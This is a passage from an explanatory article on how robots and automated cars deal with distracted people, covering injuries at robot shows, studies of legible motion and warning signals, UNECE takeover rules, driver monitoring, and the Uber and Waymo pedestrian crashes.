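The weight w_s is larger than w_p, so the partner does most of the adjusting and the striker can still reach the ball. With weights of 4 and 1, for example, moving the striker 10 cm counts as much as moving the partner 20 cm. If the software finds no acceptable pair of positions, both robots return to their default places and the next striker doesn't take over. The team may lose the point, but that is better than a collision.

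Averaging the risks is questionable if one of the players is human. Suppose the filter estimates a 90% risk for the hands and none for the feet or bodies. The average is 30%, which would fall below a lenient threshold. Requiring each risk to be low by itself would be safer.

In tests with real robots, one humanoid moved 2.15 m out of the way and back in 2.4 seconds, reaching 2.23 m/s, and it and its robot partner made more than ten alternating strikes in a row. But an external motion-capture system tracked the robots and the ball, and one planner decided where both robots went. A planner can't direct a human partner, so the robot would have to make every adjustment itself and give up the shot if the person was already in its way. Moving aside at more than 2 m/s is also dangerous if the partner has drifted to that side while following the ball.

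### Children hurt at robot shows

The injuries reported so far come mostly from shows, where the robots' movements are simpler than in tennis. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (roughly, "Robot shows are injuring people: who should guarantee safety?"), an article by Hu Shujuan for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes two of the cases (胡, 2026). In one case, in November 2025, a kindergarten group visited a science museum in Xiangyang where staff were demonstrating a robot. The staff misjudged the safe distance, and the robot kicked a five-year-old girl on the upper lip.

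In March 2026, four humanoid robots performed on a stage in a shopping mall in Linyi. Staff put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to stay back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot struck a boy with its leg during a martial arts sequence. A representative of the rental company said the robot could not interrupt the routine in time once it had received its instruction.

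There may be a physical reason for that, because a kicking humanoid stands on one leg and cannot simply freeze. But the company chose the routine, and it could easily have predicted that children would want to touch a dancing robot, just as the designer of the chess robot could have predicted a hurried move. The company could have chosen movements that the robot could safely break off, or put the kicks behind a barrier too high to climb.

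Other children have been hurt in similar ways. In a mall in Shaanxi, a dancing humanoid failed to detect a child, hit the child in the face and continued its routine, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes a humanoid in Xinjiang that reportedly struck a boy in the abdomen while performing martial arts moves near children without clear barriers.

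People in the industry disagree about the cause. A former robot renter whom Hu interviewed under a pseudonym blames human error. Operators need no license, and a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two. The engineer Zhou Di blames the equipment more. Zhou says that crowds easily block the sensors, and that many shows don't reduce the robots' force or range of movement because that would spoil the effect. Zhou recommends rigid barriers around robots that kick or swing their arms, limits on force, emergency stop buttons within reach and trained operators.

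Training would help, but it still leaves the child's safety to the operator's judgment. Even a good operator may take a second to see the child and press the stop button, and if the robot then takes up to another second to stop, the kick will already have landed. A pilot scheme in Beijing assigns safety officers to shows and uses electronic fences to keep the robots inside the performance area. Such a fence wouldn't have kept out the boy in Linyi, who went into the performance area himself.

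### Choosing a response

Stopping is the right response if the robot is stable at rest, has nobody trapped and isn't in anyone's path. A factory arm can usually meet these conditions. A robot that has pinned someone's hand should release the hand, and a robot that is blocking someone who may not see it should retreat into space that it can sense is empty. If it cannot sense what is behind it, it should usually stand still rather than back up.

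A robot playing beside a teammate should yield early, while it still has several ways to avoid a collision. A missed ball loses only a point, so the robot doesn't need to be certain that its partner is coming before it yields. In a factory, the same policy might waste so much time that it would be better to give the worker and the robot separate areas.

If the robot can't respond in time, the only protection left is to keep people away. How far away depends on who might approach. A humanoid that takes 1.3 seconds to stop needs about 2.1 m between itself and a walking adult. A child running at 3 m/s covers 3.9 m in that time, and the organizer has to add the reach of the robot's leg. A mall without that much room needs a solid barrier or a routine without kicks.

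## Can movement, lights or sounds inform a distracted person?

A robot can also show that it is about to turn, reach for something or give way. It might flash a light on the side it will turn toward, or swing its arm wide so that people can see which part it is going to pick up. These signals can only supplement defensive behavior, but busy people still notice some things, and a clear signal might spare them from stopping to guess.

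### Legible and predictable motion

*Legible motion* is motion from which an observer can quickly and correctly infer what the robot intends. The roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished it in 2013 from *predictable motion*, which is how an observer would expect the robot to move if they already knew its goal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, express the difference with two probabilities:

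- Legible motion maximizes P(goal | motion), the probability of the robot's true goal given the motion so far.
- Predictable motion maximizes P(motion | goal), the probability of the motion given the goal.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two trays that stand side by side. The predictable movement is a straight line, but for the first half of the way it looks much like a straight line to the right tray. A legible movement curves out to the left. It takes longer, but an observer can rule out the right tray almost at once. A predictable movement is also legible when the efficient path to one goal would make no sense for any other, as when a robot in a corridor drives toward one end.

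People who work beside a robot every day often already know its goals, so they may prefer predictable motion. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper found across five studies at a large warehouse that workers cared most about how the robots moved, including whether they moved consistently.

### A model of an inattentive observer

To plan a legible movement, the robot needs a model of what the observer will infer from it. Goyal and colleagues use this one:

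P(g | motion) = exp(−C(g)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(g′)/λ)

C(g) is the cost of the observed motion if the robot's goal were g, so it is high when the motion would be a roundabout way to reach g. The sum covers every goal g′ that the observer considers possible. λ (lambda) stands for the observer's inattention.

Suppose a robot drifts to the left as it approaches a pedestrian. As a way of passing on the left, this motion has a cost of 1, and as a way of passing on the right, it has a cost of 3. The pedestrian's belief then depends on λ:

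| λ | Belief that the robot will pass on the left |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 20 | 52% |

As λ grows, C/λ approaches zero for every goal, so every exponential approaches 1. The belief becomes uniform, or 50% for each side if there are two, and the pedestrian learns nothing from the motion.

A robot can make up for mild distraction by exaggerating its movements, because the person's belief depends only on the difference in cost divided by λ. If λ doubles, the difference has to double too. Producing a belief of 88% takes a difference of 2 when λ is 1 but 40 when λ is 20, and few hallways have room for a detour that large. Exaggeration also can't inform a person who never looks at the robot.

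### Passing people in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 45 people, in a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long built from room dividers. The participants played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always traveled in the opposite direction, so they met it head-on.

In the first experiment, every participant tried five controllers, the programs that steer the robot. One signaled the robot's destination, three signaled the side on which it would pass, and one only avoided collisions, without signaling anything. Of the three passing-side controllers, one picked a side at random and kept to it. The "dynamic" controller took the side the person seemed less likely to choose. Social Momentum reinforced whichever passing side the person's and robot's movements already suggested.

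| Controller | Rated competence (1 to 9) | Time from settling the pass to closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Dynamic passing side | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed passing side | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

The pass counts as settled once the person and the robot are on course to pass with their centers at least 0.8 m apart. This happened about a second or more before they were closest with the passing-side controllers, but almost at the last moment with the other two.

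People also walked more smoothly when the robot signaled a passing side. Their average acceleration, which rises with abrupt changes in speed, was significantly lower with all three passing-side controllers than with either of the other two. The controller that signaled the robot's destination did worst. Participants found it more mentally and physically demanding than the two controllers that adapted to them, and some felt they were about to bump into the robot each time. In a corridor, a robot makes its destination clear by driving straight down the middle. This doesn't show an oncoming person which side to take, and they already know where the robot is headed.

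Participants did not report that any controller was easier to read than the others. This may be because the questionnaire asked whether they could tell where the robot was going, which was obvious in a hallway with two ends.

### The same hallway with distracted walkers

In the second experiment, 45 new participants listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They encountered three of the controllers: Social Momentum, the dynamic one and the one without signals. They rated the mental demand at 8.58 on a 21-point scale and walked at 0.96 m/s, compared with 4.14 and 1.11 m/s for the undistracted group. The task therefore took some of their attention, but probably not all of it, because the rating was below the middle of the scale and 91% of the participants answered every question correctly.

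People still walked more smoothly with Social Momentum, with significantly lower acceleration than with no signal. The dynamic controller also lowered acceleration, but not significantly. The pass was settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the dynamic controller and 0.81 seconds with no signal. The ratings did not differ significantly between controllers, perhaps because distracted people paid too little attention to the robot to judge it.

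Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, whereas the λ model suggests it should help them less. They found no evidence of either. This is weak evidence that the benefit stays the same, because the undistracted participants came from the first study instead of being assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

It is also unclear whether the distracted walkers inferred anything from the robot's motion. The signaling controllers did more of the avoiding, and a robot that moves aside early leaves a clear path even for someone who never looks up. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that signaling and accommodating the person are hard to separate in the adaptive controllers. The fixed controller gives some evidence that signaling matters by itself, because the pass was settled sooner than with no signal even though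 the robot often chose the side people don't normally take. But it also did more of the avoiding than the robot without signals. Designers can use the result without settling this, since moving aside early and clearly helps in both cases.

The robot's top speed was only 0.33 m/s, which Goyal and colleagues say probably let people concentrate on their phones without fear of a collision. A gong sounded whenever the robot was ready to set off, so nobody met it unexpectedly. Most participants were young, averaging 22 years old in the first study and 24 in the second.

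A faster robot may be harder to get used to, especially around corners. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people load boxes onto a robot in a virtual warehouse. In a straight aisle, the robot's speed didn't affect how surprised or afraid they felt. When they had to walk around the end of a shelf, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s raised their average surprise from about 1.3 to 1.7 on a six-point scale and increased their mental workload. The ratings were low throughout, but they suggest that results from a slow robot in a straight hallway may not hold at a blind corner.

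### Lights and projected paths

Lights are cheap and work on robots that cannot vary their path, but people have to know what they mean. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to signal what it was doing: a strip of LEDs alone, and a small humanoid mounted on top that spoke and gestured. The team showed videos of the robot to 97 people online and the robot itself to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich.

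| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from speech and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The turn signal was a yellow light sweeping along the strip, modeled on a car's indicators. That convention apparently doesn't transfer well to a robot indoors. Flashing red for an error did much better, probably because people already associate red with faults.

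Across all messages, the average share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, even though the museum visitors had nothing to do but watch. Schreiter and colleagues had screened off the area to keep the visitors' attention on the robot, and a sound marked the start of each message. A worker tightening bolts would presumably understand even less.

A projected path needs less interpretation, because it marks the place the robot is about to use. *What Is the Robot Thinking?*, a study of a simulated manufacturing task, compared a floor display with lights on the robot's arm and a screen showing a simulation of the workspace. With visual feedback, the robot spent at least 12% less time blocked on average than it did with a control group. This is useful for a partner who keeps getting in the robot's way accidentally. But a person has to look at the floor to see a projected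 path, and a box or a workbench can hide it.

### Sounds, words and vibration

A sound can get the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025), 24 people played a typing game on their phones while a robot brought them a cup. They knew it would come once in every round, but when it arrived without a signal, waited ten seconds and left, 19 failed to notice it, according to interviews afterward. A short sound on arrival got their attention.

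Attracting attention was easier than explaining what to do. In the second part of the experiment, the robot brought two cups and played the same sound. When it indicated the correct cup only by bowing and turning it toward the person, 46% of people took that cup, about as many as would have by chance. When it also spoke and showed a picture on its screen, 96% did. With the picture, people didn't have to remember the spoken instruction until they were ready to act, because they could look at the screen when it suited them.

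The bow and turn failed, although movement helped distracted people in the hallway experiments. The difference is probably that a robot moving aside makes room for a person whether or not they understand why, while turning a tray has no effect unless the person notices it and works out what it means.

Spoken messages have to be short when people are in a hurry. *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) studied 84 people, in teams of three or four, who practiced resuscitating a mannequin with the help of a robotic supply cart. In a pilot, people could not tell what the cart's alert sounds meant. They also started searching the drawers before the cart finished saying "Kindly open drawer 1", so the researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1". In the main study, teams reported a lower workload with spoken drawer numbers and flashing lights as medication reminders than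 with a cart that gave no help.

Even one word can be too much if there is very little time. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (Lee, Paleja and colleagues, 2023), 42 people played table tennis beside a robot arm, and either partner could return the ball. The player had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to take a shot. In half the rounds, a speaker on the arm played "Mine" or "Got it" whenever the robot was going for the ball. The announcements lowered the team's score and made people feel less safe.

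Lee and colleagues suspect that the announcements overloaded players who were already tracking the ball. The score suffered mainly when the robot played badly, so players may instead have left balls to a robot that then missed them. The unskilled version of the robot returned only 30% of the balls that landed in the shared area.

The players could also call for a ball, but 45% never did. Some said calling was redundant because the robot stopped anyway when they moved in to hit the ball. A camera tracked their bodies, and the arm stopped as soon as any part of a player entered its striking area. Lee and colleagues recommend that robots in fast teamwork be "primarily defensive" and infer what people intend from how they move.

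Vibration can reach someone in a noisy hall, whichever way they are facing. *Enhancing Human-Robot Collaboration Transportation through Obstacle-Aware Vibrotactile Feedback* (2023) describes a belt for a person carrying a load with a robot. The belt vibrates to show where obstacles are and how close, including those behind the person or hidden by the load. In the *CoHaptics* experiments (Altamirano Cabrera, Heredia and colleagues, 2021), a tactile display worn on the forearm increased the minimum distance between the robot and an obstacle from 12.4 to 16.6 cm. A hand moving at 1 m/s would still cover the extra 4.2 cm in about 0.04 seconds. A distracted person may also feel the vibration without knowing what it means, and a passerby won't be wearing the device.

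### How close should a robot be before it warns someone?

*Enhancing Safety in Collaborative Workspaces*, by Cheng, Camargo and Haney, proposes using an *attention zone* to decide which workers a robot should warn. The zone is the area around a worker in which a robot's warning should be able to reach them, and a robot that enters it turns on its lights and sounds. The zone for visual signals is a fan 40 degrees wide that extends 6 m in front of the worker, and the zone for sounds is a circle with a radius of 6 m. Cheng, Camargo and Haney are researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, but the proposal is not its official position.

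The robot may not enter the smaller *avoidance zone* around the worker at all. The zone's radius is 2.4 m, the distance a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers in the 1.5 seconds between the robot's map updates.

To choose the volume, Cheng and colleagues calculate how loud a sound is at a distance d from its source:

L = 10 log₁₀(P / (4πd²I₀))

P is the acoustic power of the source in watts, and I₀ is a reference intensity of 10⁻¹² watts per square meter. A source of 0.05 watts produces about 80 decibels at 6 m. Cheng and colleagues cite an international standard, ISO 7731, which recommends that a warning be at least 15 decibels louder than the background. This warning meets the recommendation at 6 m only if the background is no louder than about 65 decibels, roughly the level of conversation.

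Making the warning louder soon conflicts with protecting people's hearing. Cheng and colleagues recommend a maximum of 85 decibels, which is loud enough only when background noise is 70 decibels or lower. They note that background noise in industrial workplaces often exceeds 85 decibels. In such workplaces, a robot cannot make its warning loud enough without exceeding the recommended maximum.

The warning may also come too late. In the simulated warehouse, the robot travels at 3 m/s. If it and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s head straight for each other, they cover the 3.6 m between the edges of the two zones in about 0.8 seconds. In that time, the worker would have to notice the signal, find the robot and choose a direction.

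In a busy building, the signals could also become almost constant. The simulated warehouse measures 80 by 100 m. If 50 people were scattered over it at random, a robot would be within 6 m of someone about half of the time. It would give most of its warnings when it was going to pass harmlessly, and such warnings lead to alarm fatigue.

Cheng and colleagues simulated the robot's route planning but did not test whether people notice the warnings. The attention zone shows where a signal can reach a worker's eyes or ears, but an absorbed worker may still miss the signal. The avoidance zone doesn't depend on the worker noticing anything, because the robot stays out of it either way.

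### When is a signal worth adding?

A signal is most useful when the robot needs the person to do something only they can do, such as taking the right cup or moving a box out of its way. It can also help when both have to choose a side to pass on, since they can block each other even when both try to give way. In these cases, a missed signal should cause only a delay.

A robot has to be safe before it signals, because a distracted person may miss the signal. *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that suggests a better meeting place by moving toward it. If the person doesn't respond, the robot slows down and asks aloud. The 30 participants had no distracting task, but this order of steps would suit busy people too, because the robot becomes more cautious when its signal fails.

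Asking people to move is riskier. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes a delivery robot that honked when a person blocked its path, but not when a box, a dog or another robot did. Honking only at people is sensible if the robot then waits until the person has moved out of the way. If it assumed the person had heard and set off again after a few seconds, it could hit a pedestrian wearing headphones.

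People can miss or misread signals, or be distracted by them, which is a good reason not to rely on signals but not a reason to leave them out. Quiet signals that people can consult when they like, such as a picture on a screen or a mark on the floor, are the least likely to distract.

A signal must not replace the limits on distance, speed and force, or justify relaxing them. A line of light on the floor around the factory worker's bench could show her how far the arm can reach, and she might use it to decide where to put her toolbox. If she steps over the line while looking at her bolts, the arm still has to stop.

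## What should an automated car do about inattentive drivers and pedestrians?

Unlike a robot arm, a car at motorway speed can't stand still and wait when nobody responds to its signal, and the person who is supposed to respond may be inside it. The danger depends on how much of the driving the car has taken over.

### What each kind of car may assume

UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries, has separate regulations for three kinds of car.

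| Kind of car | What the driver may do | What the car may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted (Regulation 171) | Supervise all the time | The driver is watching, as long as checks of hands and eyes confirm it |
| Automated with a driver on call (Regulation 157) | Something else, such as using the car's display | The driver is not watching but can respond when asked |
| Driverless (adopted in June 2026) | Anything | Nobody in the car is attending to the road |

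An assisted car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires such cars to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the eyes or head point toward the road. Its introduction says that this monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is thinking about something else.

The rules have since loosened. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), amendments binding from 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) let an assisted car start some maneuvers by itself and skip requests to hold the wheel. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW's iX3 has an approved hands-off system that uses eye tracking to verify lane changes.

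Regulation 157 covers cars that automatically keep their lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may look away but must stay available, which means belted, in the seat and awake. If the car hasn't detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it asks the driver to take over.

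A driverless car has no driver to consult. The regulation for these cars, adopted on 24 June 2026, requires manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is safe (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

### A takeover, second by second

Suppose the car is traveling at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) toward roadworks it cannot handle while the driver from the first section reads messages on its display. Under Regulation 157, the car must send a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must resume driving. If he doesn't respond, it performs a *minimal risk maneuver* to reach a safe state.

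| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and suspends the messages on its display | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 122 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and begins the minimal risk maneuver | 306 m |
| About 17.6 s | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from the tenth second | 422 m |

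The car keeps driving during the first ten seconds. It is allowed to slow down but normally not to stop. In the maneuver that follows, it should aim to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s², though it may briefly brake harder to jolt the driver into noticing. At 4.0 m/s², stopping from 30.6 m/s takes 30.6²/(2 × 4), or 117 m.

At 110 km/h, the car travels 92 m before a driver who needs three seconds takes over, and 306 m before one who needs ten. For a planned event such as these roadworks, the regulation requires the car to request a takeover early enough that it can stop before the roadworks even if the driver never responds. At this speed, the request must come at least 422 m before the roadworks, and earlier if the car brakes gently or has to change lanes.

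The car's sensors may not reach that far. The regulation requires a car with a top automated speed of 110 km/h to detect objects 110 m ahead, a distance it covers in 3.6 seconds at that speed. If the car detects a broken-down truck only at that distance, a takeover request comes too late. The car has to brake by itself, and the regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it is allowed to drive. Braking from 110 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 93 m, which leaves the car about half a second to react.

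A motorway lane is a poor place to stop, because the next driver may be inattentive too. Any car that drives itself at more than 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes during the maneuver, and must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most. That may be the hard shoulder, but if the car has no safe gap it may have to stop in its lane. After it stops, its hazard lights stay on and it may not move off without the driver. The driver must restart the car before turning the automation back on. After a severe failure, the car may begin the maneuver without waiting the ten seconds.

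An assisted car follows a different sequence, which starts when the driver looks away. Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, within five seconds the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road. Within three more, it must escalate the warning by adding a sound or vibration, or by strengthening one already in use. It must tell the driver to take control within five seconds of that escalation and begin a safe stop within ten. If every step comes as late as the rule allows, the car begins to stop 18 seconds after the driver looks away, having travelled 550 m at 110 km/h. The regulation leaves the details of the stop, including the braking, to UN Regulation 79 on steering.

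This is still much better than the older rules for assisted cars. Mütze (2024) explains in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that systems under those rules checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and allowed them to be off it for up to a minute. The system then switched itself off, at the point when it had the best evidence that nobody was driving.

### How long drivers take

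Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the car, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, or if their other task was visual. They were faster in urgent situations, when the request to take over included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which is practice most people on a real road haven't had.

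The car should also be designed for the slowest drivers rather than the average one, because the slowest are most at risk. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people take back control in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Some of the slower drivers probably took longer because there was no urgency, but a car cannot tell a driver who is finishing a sentence from one who hasn't understood the request. Ten seconds is enough for most people, and the car can perform the minimal risk maneuver for the rest.

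Assisted cars that change lanes by themselves give the driver less time. According to Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, the car must warn the driver at least three seconds before such a lane change, and the driver must be able to reject it in that time. That is close to the average takeover time, though these drivers should be faster if they are watching the road, as they are supposed to be.

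A driver can have a hand on the wheel without being in control. In a 2013 simulator study, *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but braked more and checked their mirrors less, responding before they knew what was around them. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, during which a car at 110 km/h travels more than a kilometer.

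Regulation 157 accepts a takeover much earlier than that. During a request, the car may hand over control once the driver is holding the wheel and either looking at the road or mirrors or has turned his head toward the driving task. To soften the change, the car may keep correcting the steering for a while and gradually reduce its help, and emergency braking has to stay on. A careful designer would use both, and avoid handing over in a bend or next to a merging truck if the request can wait.

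### Do warnings and lockouts work?

Drivers of ordinary cars get distracted too. Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to have a distraction warning. At a minimum, it must sound when the driver looks toward their lap or feet for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Looking at a phone held at dashboard height may therefore not trigger it. Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that the longer limit applies in towns, where there are children and cyclists. At 50 km/h a car covers 83 m in six seconds.

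Regulation 171 is stricter about where the driver looks, since the dashboard doesn't count as part of the road, but it allows five seconds before the first warning. Mütze would prefer two, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But a shorter limit would produce more unnecessary warnings, because the cameras often misjudge attentive drivers, and some drivers would respond by switching the system off. A proposal from May 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would apply the two-second limit more narrowly, stopping an assisted car from starting a maneuver if the driver has been disengaged for longer than that. A strict limit is sensible here because the car can put off a lane change without bothering anyone.

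Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, goes further than the law. Its 2026 tests give credit for detecting repeated short glances as well as single long ones, because a driver who is texting tends to look up every second or two. They also reward cars that make their emergency systems more sensitive when the driver is inattentive and that can stop safely if the driver becomes unresponsive. An earlier collision warning helps a distracted driver and has little downside for an attentive one. But the ratings are voluntary, so a car can be sold without earning these points.

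Warnings get people to respond, at least briefly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, an assisted driving system. They set off 3,858 attention warnings and usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. Over the weeks, the drivers learned that an occasional nudge was enough. Fewer warnings escalated, but the drivers did other things more often between warnings.

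A *lockout* penalizes inattention by taking the automation away. Regulation 171 requires one for the rest of the trip, at least when a driver has caused more than one emergency stop by not responding. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and suspend drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into the remedy four months later, partly because it knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Drivers still crash with the stricter warnings, but that doesn't mean the remedy failed, since nobody knows how many crashes it prevented.

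Governments are extending hands-off driving without much better evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* reproduces minutes in which China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules for assisted cars before amending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The task force's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The parent committee's chair said the committee would welcome data.

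### A camera that nobody checked

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the seat whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in 2019.

The operator had been glancing down at her phone throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The car had a camera pointed at her, but Uber's managers rarely used the recordings to check whether operators were paying attention, and the system did not warn her when she looked away. Uber had also recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included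 Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with complacency.

The monitoring equipment worked but didn't protect anyone. A recording can be useful for training or discipline, but the car has to respond to an inattentive driver within seconds, by warning her and then slowing down.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg without the operator's help 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away and traveling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped in about 32 m. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her previous movements, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software recognized an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking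 for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself.

These choices relied on other people paying attention, with the operator catching what the software missed and pedestrians crossing where they were supposed to.

### Pedestrians who don't look

The UN rules require fairly little of a car that meets a pedestrian. Under Regulation 157, a car traveling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only has to reduce the potential for a collision. That is reasonable for motorways, where pedestrians aren't allowed, but 5 km/h is 1.4 m/s, slower than the 1.6 m/s that factory robots have to allow for. The requirement to avoid a collision doesn't cover a running child or anyone who steps out from behind a van.

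In a city, planning software usually predicts several paths that each pedestrian might take and chooses a speed that is acceptable for all the likely ones. For example, a woman looking at her phone may be walking toward the curb 40 m ahead of a car traveling at 50 km/h. The car needs half a second to begin braking. If it responds immediately to the possibility that she will keep walking, it can stop before reaching her by braking at about 2.9 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If it first waits one second to see whether she stops, it must brake at 5.0 m/s². If it waits a second and a half, it must brake at 7.9 m/s², close to the limit of its tires on a dry road.

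If the car yields early and she stops at the curb, it has lost only a few seconds, which is minor in comparison. Her phone is a good reason for the car to slow down sooner but, as with the robot arm, the car shouldn't speed up just because she glances in its direction.

A car cannot predict the movements of a pedestrian it cannot see. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye, includes a rule for limited visibility. The rule requires the car to allow for road users it cannot see yet, within reasonable limits on how fast they might appear.

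A simplified calculation shows what this involves. Suppose the car is passing a parked van and leaves a gap g between the van's side and its own path. A person comes out at speed u and needs g/u seconds to cross the gap. If the car is close enough, its front will already have passed by then. Otherwise it has to stop before reaching her. The hardest case is a car that would arrive exactly when she does, at a distance of v·g/u. With a reaction time t and braking b, the car can stop within that distance only if:

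v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ v·g/u, or v ≤ 2b(g/u − t)

A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can safely go no faster than 5.25 m/s, or 19 km/h, when a person 1.5 m from its path could walk out at 1.6 m/s. Widening the gap to 2 m raises the limit to 32 km/h, so moving over helps a great deal where the street is wide enough. If a child runs out at 3 m/s, no speed is safe with a 1.5 m gap, because the child reaches the car's path just as the brakes begin to work. With a 2 m gap, the limit is 7 km/h.

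An automated car's planner has to accept some risk and choose where to accept it, because no car drives at 7 km/h past every parked van in case someone runs out. The car should slow down a lot outside a school at the end of the day, when it is easy to foresee a child running into the road. It can reasonably assume this is less likely on a wide road at four in the morning.

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimated with its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at impact that it would have had with the human driver. US regulators opened an investigation into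 the accident, including whether the car should have been going slower near a school at that hour, which a comparison of reaction times cannot settle.

Waymo's record with pedestrians is good. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles to estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on how many human crashes go unreported, but these problems can't easily explain such a large gap. However, the data don't separate distracted pedestrians from others, and one company's results are weak evidence about cars with different software.

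### Does caution breed carelessness?

If the car protects inattentive people, they may become even less attentive. There is good evidence of this among drivers of assisted cars. Mütze cites a study by Dunn and colleagues in which experienced users were almost twice as likely to drive distracted when the assistance was on, and one by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers disengaged more the longer they used it. UNECE warns in the introduction to Regulation 171 that drivers supervise less as the system gets better.

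ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) concludes that hands-off assistance encourages inattention, because it lets the car do nearly everything while the driver remains fully responsible. This is a strong objection to relying on drivers to supervise the car, but a much weaker one to having the car behave defensively. Drivers become complacent because the car handles ordinary traffic smoothly for hours, and making it less likely to stop when the driver is unresponsive wouldn't change that. A minimal risk maneuver also does little to reward inattention, since the driver ends up at the roadside with the hazard lights on and has to restart the car before using the automation again.

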